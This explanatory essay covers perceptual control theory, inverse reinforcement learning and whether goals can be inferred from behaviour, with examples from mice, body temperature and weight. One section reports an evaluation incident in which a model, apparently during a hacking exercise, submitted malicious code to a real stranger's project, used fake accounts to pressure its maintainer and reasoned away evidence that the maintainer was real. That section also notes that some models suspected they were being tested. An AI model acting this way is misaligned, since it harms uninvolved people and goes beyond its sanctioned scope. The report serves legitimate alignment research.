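In an email discussion, *Two Views of Control-System Models*, the control engineer Blom (1993) put a different kind of objection to Powers. Some agents do not seem to be holding anything at a set value. For example, a high jumper wants to jump as high as possible, and the fastest way to fly to Mars is to accelerate at full thrust to the midpoint, turn round, and brake at full thrust the rest of the way.

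Powers replied that most jumpers are usually trying to clear a bar, and sometimes skip a height to save their strength. Once in the air, a jumper cannot change the path of their centre of gravity, so they control the approach, the take-off and the position of the body instead. Blom objected that his imaginary jumper was training to set a record that would last for years and did want the greatest possible height. Because the example was Blom's, Powers couldn't answer it by giving the jumper another goal.

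Powers had a better answer to this case. A jumper with a reference of a kilometre would have such a large error that the output would stick at its maximum and control would be lost. The jumper would perform best by setting the reference just above what the greatest effort can achieve and raising it gradually over many jumps. On an ordinary jump, this person would look exactly like someone maximising height. A springier track might distinguish them, because someone with a fixed reference would ease off once that height became easy to reach.

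The rocket can also have a reference without holding anything steady. Suppose a spacecraft has to travel 200 metres, starting and finishing at rest, and can speed up or slow down by 1 metre per second each second. With x metres left, the highest speed from which it can still stop in time is √(2x). The craft can use this changing speed as its reference, accelerating while it is below that speed and braking once it reaches it. If nothing disturbs the craft, it will start braking at the 100-metre mark, when its speed is 14.1 metres per second. If something pushes it to 15 metres per second by the 80-metre mark, it will start braking at about 84 metres and still stop in the right place, whereas a craft that braked on a timer would overshoot.

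But nothing in this spacecraft represents the aim of arriving as soon as possible. That aim explains only why an engineer would choose the rule. Maximising can therefore explain why an agent has a particular reference even if the agent doesn't maximise anything.

Some agents do search for a maximum, however. Blom pointed out that Powers himself was doing this in trying to find the best possible fit between a model and a person. Powers agreed, and compared it to focusing a lens, where you can't tell from the size of the error which way to turn. He said this kind of control does happen, but is "not very common" and "not very tight".

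Blom also reported that a 1992 study of limb movement by William Levine and Gerald Loeb found "a substantial deviation from the optimal control model". He thought this was partly because a mathematically optimal jump would injure the jumper before feedback from the joints could prevent it. A modeller could add the risk of injury to the cost function, but adding a new term after every failure would make almost any behaviour optimal.

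### A theory with few followers

Powers, Marken or Bourbon wrote or co-wrote 11 of the 13 tracking studies that Parker reviewed, and Parker was an author of one of the other two. The basic effects are large and easy to reproduce, but supporters of the theory chose nearly all the tasks and built the rival models that predicted less well. Cao and colleagues, who had no stake in the theory, found a feedforward path that the simplest control model lacks.

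Parker suggests that the theory has not joined the mainstream partly because its supporters had left some criticisms unanswered. In particular, they had not used a computer model to test its hierarchical solution to the problem of delay, or fitted its account of learning to human data. Two supporters, Bourbon and Powers, also asked a lot of behavioural scientists, telling them they could either cling to theories that don't fit the world or "abandon many cherished notions". They first published this in *Closed Loop*, a journal sent to members of their own Control Systems Group, and a version appeared in a journal of human-computer studies only in 1999. Blom thought that even the term "reference level" put psychologists off, because it made them think of homeostasis, in which the body keeps its internal conditions constant.

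Outsiders have found the higher levels of the hierarchy especially hard to accept. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex blog post about Powers's 1973 book, is fairly sympathetic to his account of muscles and posture but asks how anyone could test whether Lenin was controlling for communism. If someone took away his pen and paper and he didn't find another way to promote communism, a control theorist could say that he had been controlling his social status instead. This criticism is fair if the theorist names the variable only after seeing the result, but it has less force if the theorist names it beforehand and predicts how strongly the person will resist the disturbance, as experimenters do in tracking tasks.

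Nobody has done this convincingly for communism, and there is little evidence of this kind even for everyday activities. According to an article in The Psychologist, one of perceptual control theory's key predictions is that computer models based on it can match a particular individual's behaviour in a real-world task. Five years later, *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory* still listed finding the controlled variables in real-world tasks as future work.

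## Does inferring a reward function avoid the problem?

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to infer what the agent might be trying to maximise. It looks for a reward function that would make the behaviour the best available, or nearly the best. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and a program searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. Control engineers use a similar method, inverse optimal control, to infer a cost that the agent keeps low. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Kalman asked in 1964 whether observing an optimal controller could reveal the coefficients of its cost function.

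Inferring a reward function seems easier than the test for the controlled variable, because the analyst doesn't have to guess one variable at a time or assume the agent has an internal reference.

How accurate the inferred reward must be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it doesn't have to capture an expert's real motives if it is only used to help a machine imitate the expert. Someone who wants to know what the agent is after, or to predict what it will do in new surroundings, does need the real motives.

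### Many rewards for one behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ng and Russell published in 2000, described the full set of reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal. The set is usually large, a problem they called degeneracy. Suppose a mouse at a fork always turns left towards cheese rather than right towards water. A reward of 1 for cheese and 0 for water explains this, and so does 100 for cheese and 99 for water. A reward of 0 for everything also fits, because turning left is then as good as any other choice.

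Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out a reward of 0 for everything, but it is only a rule of thumb. It would make a mouse with a faint preference for cheese appear to have a strong one.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Rescaling rewards, like rescaling utilities, doesn't change what the agent should do, as Amin and Singh note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The ambiguity matters when two rewards fit the behaviour we have seen but predict different behaviour elsewhere. We then need to watch the agent in other tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers an agent that has its own reward function and also receives a known reward in each task. Two candidates for the agent's own reward lead to the same optimal behaviour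 in every possible task only if they differ by a constant.

For the mouse, the known reward could be sugar on the right-hand path. A mouse whose preference for cheese over water is worth 1 gram of sugar will switch to that path when it has more than 1 gram on it, while a mouse whose preference is worth 100 grams will need more than 100. This is similar to Powers's method of adding free food until an animal stops pressing a lever.

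Animals don't make the same choice every time, so many methods assume an agent chooses better actions more often. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the value of the action, including everything that follows from it, and λ sets how random the choices are. If λ is 1 and the mouse turns left three times out of four, the value of turning left must exceed that of turning right by ln 3, or about 1.1.

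The choices still don't show where that value comes from. There could be a crumb worth 1.1 at the start of the left-hand path, or the path could lead to a room worth 1.1 more than the other room. Cao and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is general. Whatever value we assign to the agent being in each situation, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the agent's behaviour. A maze with 5 places and 3 moves from each has 15 unknown rewards, but the frequencies of the mouse's choices give only 10 independent numbers, which leaves 5 unknowns.

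They also proved that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments is enough to determine its reward function, apart from a constant added to every reward. Suppose the experimenter swaps the two rooms but leaves the crumb where it is. Once the mouse has learned the new layout, it will still turn left three times out of four if it wants the crumb, but will turn right three times out of four if it wants the room. The proof assumes that the agent wants the same things in both environments and understands how each one works.

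### When the target and the cost are both unknown

The same ambiguity arises with the cursor and stick. As we have seen, a person who minimises (r − p)² + w·o², where w is the importance of effort, behaves exactly like a control loop with a reference of r and a gain of 1/w. The cursor settles at

p = (r + w·d)/(1 + w)

Suppose one person wants the cursor at 10 and doesn't mind effort, so w is 0. Another wants it at 15 but dislikes effort, with a w of 0.5, which is equivalent to a gain of 2. The table shows where each leaves the cursor.

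| Disturbance | Wants 10, effort costs nothing | Wants 15, effort is costly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 |
| −6 | 10 | 8 |

Without a disturbance, both people hold the stick and the cursor at 10, so their records will look the same however many we collect. An analyst who assumes that effort doesn't reduce reward will conclude that both want the cursor at 10, which is wrong by 5 for the second person.

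Two different disturbances are enough to tell them apart. The second person's cursor moves up by 1 when the disturbance rises by 3, so w/(1 + w) is 1/3 and w is 0.5. The undisturbed position, 10, equals r/(1 + w), so r is 15. Fitting a cost function therefore requires the same kind of data as fitting a control loop.

*Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for systems with several variables and a fixed, unknown target. The analyst can recover both the target and the relative costs if the observed states vary enough and some technical conditions hold. (One of these conditions can't hold for a single cursor, but the paper notes that it isn't strictly necessary.) Even then, the analyst can't recover a target for anything the agent attaches no cost to. A system that controls temperature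 and ignores humidity behaves the same way whatever humidity target we assign to it.

People's imperfect senses create another ambiguity. Someone who corrects only part of a deviation may want to avoid effort, or may be unsure where the cursor is. In *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) therefore distinguish two inference problems. The person infers the state of the world from noisy senses, and the experimenter infers the person's costs from the resulting movements. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) describes a later method that can separate a person's uncertainty about what they see from the costs that guide their behaviour, even when the experimenter has no record of the person's control signals.

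*Using Optimal Control to Disambiguate the Effect of Depression* gives a practical reason to make such distinctions. Participants used a joystick to drive a virtual car to a stop sign as quickly as possible without crossing the line. Someone who stops short may have aimed short to be safe (goal-setting), been unwilling to make the effort (motivation), or had trouble controlling the joystick (movement). Depression could affect any of the three.

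### Bad aim or a different target

These methods assume that the agent does what is best for it, apart from some noise. But people also make systematic mistakes. For example, many people would rather have £110 in 31 days than £100 in 30 days, but would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, and no constant rate fits both choices. An analyst who makes this assumption may mistake the inconsistency for noise or a change in what the person values. According to Skalse and Abate, experiments by Chan and colleagues confirmed that the wrong model of how people choose can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

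Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate people's goals from their mistakes, so trying to infer both together doesn't solve the problem. They describe an agent as a reward function paired with a "planner", which is the rule that turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and limitations. A darts player who always hits the wall, for example, may have terrible aim or may want to hit the wall.

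For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This remains true even if we know what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching them in more environments doesn't help the way it did with the mouse. An assistant that assumes nothing about a person's rationality can't serve them safely, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits their behaviour would make the result at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

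Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They point out that, by this measure, three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation of it can be.

| What the agent values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
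| Nothing | It ignores rewards and does what the person does |
| Doing what the person does | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Not doing what the person does | It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Any complete explanation of the behaviour must be enough to generate it, and only a few more lines of code are needed to turn the behaviour into one of these pairs. So none of the three can be much longer than the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation will be longer, because it must also specify which of the person's choices are mistakes, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information. For instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they offer for goods. We would call this a bias, but we wouldn't call it a bias when someone pays more for chocolate they like.

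This last step is open to question. A sensible explanation may be complicated, but that doesn't show that it is longer than the absurd ones, because each of those has to contain a description of everything the person does. If goals and plans really produce human behaviour, the shortest description of the behaviour might include them. Physics also allows an absurd theory, whose only law is that whatever happens, happens, yet few people would conclude from this that physicists can't find the laws of nature. The comparison isn't exact, because physicists, unlike someone inferring a person's goals, don't have to decide which events were mistakes.

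Their other argument about simplicity is harder to answer. Suppose a woman wants her children to be happy and usually chooses well. We could also suppose she wants them to be miserable and plans so badly that she usually chooses actions that make them happy. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, and the programs that encode them differ in length by little more than two minus signs.

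Control theorists avoid this problem by assuming a particular planner, the rule o = G(r − p). Someone could describe the same loop as a system that hates having the cursor at 10 and always makes the worst choice. No disturbance would distinguish the two descriptions, because they predict the same behaviour. The difference doesn't matter if we only want to predict what the agent will do, but it does if we want to help the agent, which was Armstrong and Mindermann's main concern.

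We can't tell from a control model which references a person would endorse, either. Someone who is trying to give up smoking may have one reference for the effect of nicotine and another for being a non-smoker. Deciding which is the person's real goal and which is a weakness requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They think people must share many such assumptions, since we often agree about what other people want and when they are being irrational.

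We can learn about someone's planner by giving them tasks in which we know the goal. In Powers's first two experiments, for example, an observer could measure a subject's gain while the subject keeps the cursor at a known mark, and then use that gain to infer the reference when the subject chooses a different position. This also assumes that the subject accepted the experimenter's goal and that the gain stays the same in the second task. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps and found significant practical difficulties.

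### When a changing goal looks like indifference

The assumption that people make better choices more often can also lead an analyst to miss a goal completely. Suppose a mouse is hungry on odd-numbered days and thirsty on even-numbered days, and always turns left for cheese when hungry and right for water when thirsty. Over 30 days, it makes 15 left turns and 15 right turns. An analyst who doesn't know about the hunger and thirst will fit the noisy-choice model with equal values for cheese and water, and conclude that the mouse is indifferent between them, even though it has a definite preference each day.

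The model treats the mouse's changing thirst as randomness in its choices, much as a regression leaves a changing reference in its residual. This also leads to bad predictions. Suppose the experimenter puts a barrier in front of the water, and climbing it reduces the mouse's reward by 2 units when λ is 1. An indifferent mouse would now choose the cheese 88% of the time. The real mouse, if it is thirsty enough to climb, will still choose the water every other day.

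The order of the choices would reveal the pattern in this case, because left and right turns alternate perfectly. An analyst can also fit several reward functions and use an algorithm to infer which one applied to each choice. But the analyst has to limit how many goals the agent may have and how often it may change them. If the mouse can have a new goal every time it reaches the fork, the analyst can find goals to fit any sequence of turns, and those goals won't help predict the next turn.

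MacDermott and colleagues, whose definition of goal-directedness Rajcic and Søgaard quote, built a measure from the same noisy-choice idea. They take a candidate utility function and find the amount of randomness with which it best predicts the agent's choices. The score is how much better these predictions are than treating every action as equally likely. A mouse choosing between two paths, one of which leads to cheese, scores ln 2 (about 0.69, using natural logarithms) on the utility function "get cheese" if it always goes to the cheese. It scores 0.13 if it goes there three times out of four, and 0 if it chooses at random.

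The mouse with alternating needs also scores 0 on this utility function. With a function that values cheese on hungry days and water on thirsty days, it scores 0.69. So a low score may mean that the agent has no goal, or only that the analyst hasn't thought of the right one. The test for the controlled variable has the same weakness.

### Changing how actions work

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. An experimenter could test the mouse by making the left turn lead to the water and the right turn lead to the cheese. If the mouse changes direction after it has learned the new arrangement, it was turning left because of where the turn led. If it keeps turning left, it may just have a habit.

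Kenton and colleagues would change what the stick does and see whether the person adopts a new rule. A disturbance instead pushes the cursor without changing what the stick does, and a simple control loop can cancel the push without changing its rule. The simple control model passes the test for the controlled variable, but it ran away from the target when Powers and Marken reversed the handle. Without the second level they added, it isn't an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense.

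Most of Hershberger's chicks kept chasing their food away. They hardly adapted to the new effect of their movements, but they were obviously trying to get the food. I think this shows that failing to adapt is weak evidence against having a goal, because an agent may want something and be unable to learn a new way of getting it.

Langosco and colleagues found a related problem in 2022. They trained a program to play a video game in which it collected a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the right had earned the same reward throughout training, just as the room and the thermostat had been at the same temperature until someone lit the candle. Inverse reinforcement learning couldn't have distinguished the two goals using only the training games.

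### Replaying an AI security incident

By 2026, researchers were asking similar questions about language models that carry out long tasks. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests used deliberately permissive conditions, including access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

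In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. In its written reasoning, the model had described the people it was attacking as simulated. This suggests a fairly innocent explanation, that the model meant to stay within the rules of the exercise but was mistaken about who was part of it. If so, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

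Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. During long tasks, the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The team took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and prepared 16 edits to it, writing, for instance, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would have consequences for real people. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied realistic responses. Separately, the team asked the model directly about the situation.

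With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack just as often as before. Even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The team counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

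The team added the edits in random bundles of up to 16, so the experiment can't show how much any single fact influenced the model's answers. This matters less for the model's behaviour, because even the full set of edits didn't stop the attacks. The result is strong evidence against the innocent explanation if the model's answers show what it believed while it was working, but it may have treated the question differently when asked directly.

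A second explanation, that the model's goal was to get the flag regardless of who got hurt, doesn't fit perfectly either. One of the edits added a note that nothing in the exercise used the maintainer's software, so the attack wouldn't lead to the flag. A model whose only goal was the flag, and which treated this note as true, should have tried something else.

The model may also have been following its own plan. The edited summary still listed the attack on the project among the next steps, and the added section contained an instruction not to carry it out. This would explain why the section had such a large effect while the facts had so little effect. A further experiment could delete the plan but keep all the facts. Another could add an easy, authorised route to the flag, since a model whose goal was the flag should then abandon the attack.

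Järviniemi and colleagues favour another explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of simulation, although many real programmers have such files. As the attack went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated. But another AI model judged that the new information suggested the maintainer was real in 18 of 25 runs, and simulated in only one.

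The team thinks the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, but says this is difficult to analyse. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument explains part of the difficulty. If we call the behaviour "motivated reasoning", we place the fault in the planner and assume that the model cared about not harming people but explained away the evidence. The fault could instead be in the reward, with the model giving little weight to harming people. A strong enough bias can account for any number of ignored facts, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart by observing behaviour. Knowing how the model was trained might help, but when Anthropic investigated similar biased reasoning in a separate incident, it couldn't identify a single cause.

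Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an unauthorised target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included the claim that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

The low figures must be interpreted just as carefully. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never tried to deliver the code. GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might have attacked if doing so had been easier, much as the car on the steep hill would have gone faster with a stronger engine. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. But the newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they act as intended, much more often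 than Mythos 5, whose reasoning raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have had better aims or been better at recognising the test.

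## Can behaviour show that a reference exists inside the agent?

An observer who cannot tell whether an agent has changed its aims or noticed the test would like to look inside it. In a control model, the thing to look for is the reference. But simple algebra can remove the reference from the model without changing any prediction. The rule o = G(r − p) is the same as o = Gr − Gp, and if the gain and the reference are both constant, Gr is just a number. Calling it c gives

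o = c − Gp

A person with a gain of 30 who wants the cursor at 10 follows the rule o = 300 − 30p. Another person might not care where the cursor is, but have a fixed habit of holding the stick at 300 millimetres when the cursor is in the middle and lowering it by 30 for each millimetre the cursor rises. The two would respond identically to every disturbance and to a weaker or stronger stick. The test for the controlled variable would show that both control the cursor, and would give the same estimate of the reference for both.

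Powers knew this, since his 1978 analysis began with an adjustable constant and left the reference out. Someone who says the agent has a reference must therefore mean more than that the constant exists.

We could add the assumption that the reference stays the same when the gain changes. Suppose both people become half as sensitive to the cursor. The first now follows o = 15(10 − p), and with no disturbance the cursor settles at about 9.4. If the second person's constant is still 300, the rule becomes o = 300 − 15p and the cursor settles at 18.75, a difference an observer could easily see.

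But the result depends on where the change occurs. If the muscles weaken, the whole output halves, and both people follow o = 150 − 15p. Also, a system that subtracts Gp from c already compares two internal quantities, and we could call c its reference and Gp its perception. The two descriptions differ only in which quantities can vary separately.

We could also require that the agent can change the constant while its surroundings stay the same, as Powers's subjects did when they chose their own cursor positions. A change alone isn't enough, because a worn metal part can make an old thermostat start switching at a different temperature. The change is more convincing if it keeps something else under control. Mr Smith, for example, turned round when he heard that the shop had sold out of newspapers, because he still wanted one. An observer who had guessed that he wanted a newspaper could have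 predicted the turn.

A black-box model could include the news about the shop as a second input. But the news would have no such effect on Mr Smith if he already had a newspaper, so the model must also include a record of whether he has one and whether he still wants one. That record is an internal state with the same function as a reference. Behaviour can therefore give good evidence for such a state, though it doesn't show what the state is made of. In much the same way, the vending machine's behaviour shows that it registers the first coin.

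### A signal, a stance or a label

Realists about references think that a reference is a signal one could find inside the agent. Yin holds this view and thinks the closest existing idea to a reference is the physiologist's "set point", the value at which the body keeps something like its temperature. On Yin's account, an outsider can influence an animal's references only indirectly, by depriving it of something essential or by manipulating its nervous system. Realists must therefore predict that some part of the animal's anatomy carries the reference, and that altering this part would change the value the animal defends.

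The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a less demanding view, the intentional stance, on which we may treat a system as having goals and beliefs if doing so helps us predict it. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to control. An observer chooses a "good set" of states, such as room temperatures between 19 and 25 degrees. A thermostat is a good regulator if, from at least some starting states, the temperature will stay in that set forever. The goal is part of the observer's description, and another observer could choose a wider range.

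Some choices of good set still fit the behaviour better than others. If a thermostat keeps the room between 20 and 21 degrees, an observer who chooses 23 to 25 as the good set will find that the room doesn't stay in that range. Virgo and colleagues follow Dennett in saying that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, even though the interpretation is optional.

Critics of control theory also object that one can invent a reference for anything. Saying that someone looking for a partner has a reference for having one only renames what we already knew. The difficult part is explaining how the person recognises a suitable partner and decides what to do. This is a good objection to many everyday uses of the theory, but it is weaker against Bourbon and Powers's tracking model, which successfully predicted behaviour under a new disturbance. In physiology, researchers can also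 measure the quantities in the loop, so the dispute about references is not only about wording.

### Does the body have a set temperature?

Some small mammals save energy when food is short by entering torpor, a state in which they use less oxygen and let their bodies cool. Sunagawa and Takahashi (2016), in *Hypometabolism during Daily Torpor in Mice*, wanted to know whether a torpid mouse lowers its set point or merely defends it less strongly. They took food away from mice for 24 hours, in surroundings at various temperatures, and recorded each animal's body temperature and oxygen use. Their model is a control equation:

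heat production = H × (set point − body temperature)

If we plot heat production against body temperature, the gain, H, gives the slope of the line, and the set point is the body temperature at which the line reaches zero. Each range in the table has an estimated 89% chance of containing the true value. Gain and heat loss are in millilitres of oxygen per gram per hour per degree.

| | Normal | Torpid |
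|---|---|---|
| Set point | 36.1 to 37.2°C | 30.9 to 34.7°C |
| Gain | 2.79 to 7.36 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Heat loss | 0.228 | 0.144 |
| Lowest body temperature, in surroundings at 12°C | 35.4°C | 27.4°C |

The gain fell by 91.5%, while the set point fell by only 3.79 degrees. The model implies that if only the set point had fallen, mice in surroundings at 12 degrees would have cooled to about 32 degrees instead of 27. Someone who took a torpid mouse's actual temperature to be its goal would therefore be wrong by about 5 degrees.

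This shows that the constant and the gain can change by very different amounts in a real animal. But the set point here is only the intercept of a fitted line, found by extending the line to zero heat production, which no living mouse reaches. Sunagawa and Takahashi use the term for whatever temperature the body's mechanisms jointly drive it towards, without claiming that one signal represents it. The line also failed in the coldest surroundings, at 8 degrees, where torpid mice were warmer and used more oxygen than it predicted. This suggests that another mechanism had started to produce heat.

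Romanovsky (2007), in *Thermoregulation*, argues that mammals have no single set point for temperature. Largely independent loops, each with its own sensors and nerve pathways, control shivering, sweating, widening the blood vessels in the skin and moving somewhere warmer. Each loop responds to a different combination of skin and deep-body temperatures. The loops seem coordinated because they all affect the same body. When shivering warms an animal, for example, the warmth turns off other responses to cold. Romanovsky therefore prefers the term "balance point" for the temperature at which the body settles.

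Ordinary temperature records can't settle this, just as ordinary records of the cursor couldn't reveal the conflict between one system aiming for 0 and another aiming for 10, which together behaved like a single system aiming for 5. Disabling one of the two systems would reveal the conflict, because the cursor would move to the other's reference, 0 or 10. If both had been aiming for 5, the cursor would stay close to 5.

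Bacterial toxins that send a rat into shock create a similar natural experiment. The temperature below which the rat starts producing extra heat falls by 2 degrees, but the temperature above which it widens the blood vessels in its tail to lose heat falls by a few tenths of a degree at most. If a single set point controlled both responses, the two thresholds should have moved together. Defenders of the single set point reply that a rat in shock needs narrow blood vessels to maintain its blood pressure, so its tail isn't free to regulate temperature. Romanovsky answers that the reason doesn't matter if the thresholds can move independently, and cites other cases in which they do.

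This is a strong argument against a single reference for the whole body, but not against references in general. Each loop still has a threshold, and Romanovsky objects to calling these thresholds set points mainly because the term causes confusion. In the account he favours, by Kobayashi and colleagues, a sensory nerve cell fires at a certain temperature and, through other cells, switches on a response. The cell receives no separate signal for what the temperature should be. The threshold is a constant in the agent function, like the second person's habit with the stick. But the toxins shifted one threshold by 2 degrees, so something in the body can adjust these constants.

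### Does body weight have a target?

Researchers disagree even more about body weight. *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* compares the set-point model, in which the body senses its weight or fat and acts to restore a fixed value, to cruise control. In the settling-point model, weight settles where diet, lifestyle and constitution balance. In a third model, the body acts only when its weight passes an upper or lower limit. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* reports no consensus on which of the three is correct.

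People often regain weight after losing it, but this doesn't prove that they have a set point. Suppose a man burns 25 more kilocalories a day for every extra kilogram he carries, and always eats the same amount. If he loses 5 kilograms during an illness, he will burn 125 fewer kilocalories a day than he eats. He will slowly return to his old weight, although nothing in him compares his weight with a target.

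To find out whether the body controls its weight, we have to see whether eating changes to oppose a disturbance. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* describes experiments in which rats ate more when researchers diluted their food, and animals ate less when researchers pumped liquid food into their stomachs. After the pumping stopped, the animals kept eating less than usual until their weight returned to normal. Two overfed rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days. If weight merely settled, the animals should have gone back to their usual meals at once.

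Diabetes drugs called SGLT2 inhibitors provide a comparable disturbance in people. They make the kidneys pass sugar into the urine, so patients lose calories without eating less. Patients lose less weight than expected from the missing calories. Using a mathematical model of this weight loss, researchers estimated that people eat about 95 kilocalories more a day for each kilogram they lose. *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau* uses this figure as the normal strength of the feedback. *Central Responses to SGLT2 Inhibition* warns against treating the extra eating as a direct measurement of appetite or food intake, because it is inferred from body weight.

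With these figures, a drug that drained 240 kilocalories a day would take 9.6 kilograms off the man in the example if he ate the same as before. If his appetite responded, he would lose only 2. This is a large difference, and a good reason to believe in feedback. It is a weaker reason to believe in a set point, because the model's equation has the familiar ambiguity:

change in eating = −P − k × change in weight

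P is the strength of a treatment and k is the strength of the feedback. If k is 95 kilocalories a day per kilogram, a drug that cuts eating by 950 kilocalories a day at the starting weight has the same effect as one that lowers a target weight by 10 kilograms. We can't tell from the equation which of these the drug does.

The set-point and settling-point models are also more alike than they sound. The man's loop gain is 95/25, or 3.8, so his body would cancel only about four fifths of a steady disturbance, and the rest would still affect his weight. A person could therefore have a target weight and still get heavier when food became richer or cheaper.

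The two-limit model makes the clearer prediction that a small energy drain on someone in the middle of the permitted range should produce no extra eating, whereas a set point would produce some at any weight. *Obesity* sets out John Speakman's evolutionary argument for two limits. Extra fat lowers an animal's risk of starving but raises its risk of being caught by a predator. These effects nearly cancel over a wide range, so there is little natural selection for one exact weight. The same review reports that Tam and colleagues disturbed the energy balance of mice and concluded that the animals had no set point for fat.

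Evidence from weight-loss drugs is also inconclusive. *Weight Reduction with GLP-1 Agonists and Paths for Discontinuation* describes a trial in which participants stopped taking semaglutide after 68 weeks. At 120 weeks they had regained much of the weight but were still 5.6% lighter than at the start, and the regain seemed to be slowing. The drug may have changed the weight at which they settle, but the regain would also slow if they were approaching their old weight, so a longer trial would have been more informative.

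### Looking for a reference in the brain

Yin's laboratory has looked for references by recording from nerve cells. Barter, Yin and colleagues (2015), in *Basal Ganglia Outputs Map Instantaneous Position Coordinates during Behavior*, recorded from the substantia nigra pars reticulata in moving mice. This is one of the areas from which the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, send signals to other areas that control movement. Most of the cells fired faster or slower according to the horizontal or vertical position of the mouse's head. Yin interprets such signals as references for lower systems that control the position of the body.

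A signal that follows the position of a mouse's head could be a reference for that position or a perception of it. When control is good, the two are almost the same. In the cursor example with a gain of 30 and a reference that varied as much as the disturbance, the reference correlated above 0.999 with the cursor's position. It would therefore be hard to tell a reference from a perception in recordings from a freely moving mouse. An experimenter could separate them by pushing the mouse's head to one side, which would change a perception but not a reference.

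Another possible test is to stimulate the cells. A control loop cancels most of any disturbance added to its output, but it follows a change in its reference. So if stimulation moves the mouse's head to a new position, and the mouse resists pushes away from that position, the cells probably do more than drive muscles. But the stimulation might instead have given the mouse a false sense of where its head was, just as a candle near a thermostat makes it misread the room's temperature. To rule this out, the experimenter could check whether stimulation also affects another behaviour that uses the same perception, such as the mouse's aim when it grooms its face.

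A similar problem arises in research on temperature. *Thermal challenge and food intake* describes a group of cells in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps regulate body temperature. Activating these cells makes mice cold and immobile. The review interprets this state as a regulated lowering of the set point, but the mice could also become cold because the cells reduce the gain. Plotting heat production against body temperature, as Sunagawa and Takahashi did, can help separate the two effects.

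### Does a purposeful agent need a model of its world?

A reference specifies what an agent wants. Kennaway argued that the agent doesn't need a model of its world to get it, contrary to what many people assume. Kennaway used "model" to mean a set of signals that relate to one another as the corresponding things in the world do. A thermostat, Kennaway's example, has a rule for when to turn the heating on and off, but this rule doesn't represent anything outside the thermostat.

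Some readers replied that the thermostat's sensor carries information about the room, so it must contain a model of some kind. Kennaway answered that a thermometer carries the same information but controls nothing, so this trivial model can't explain the control. Others pointed out that the thermostat's designer had a model of how heating works. Kennaway agreed, but said the designer had not put that model into the thermostat.

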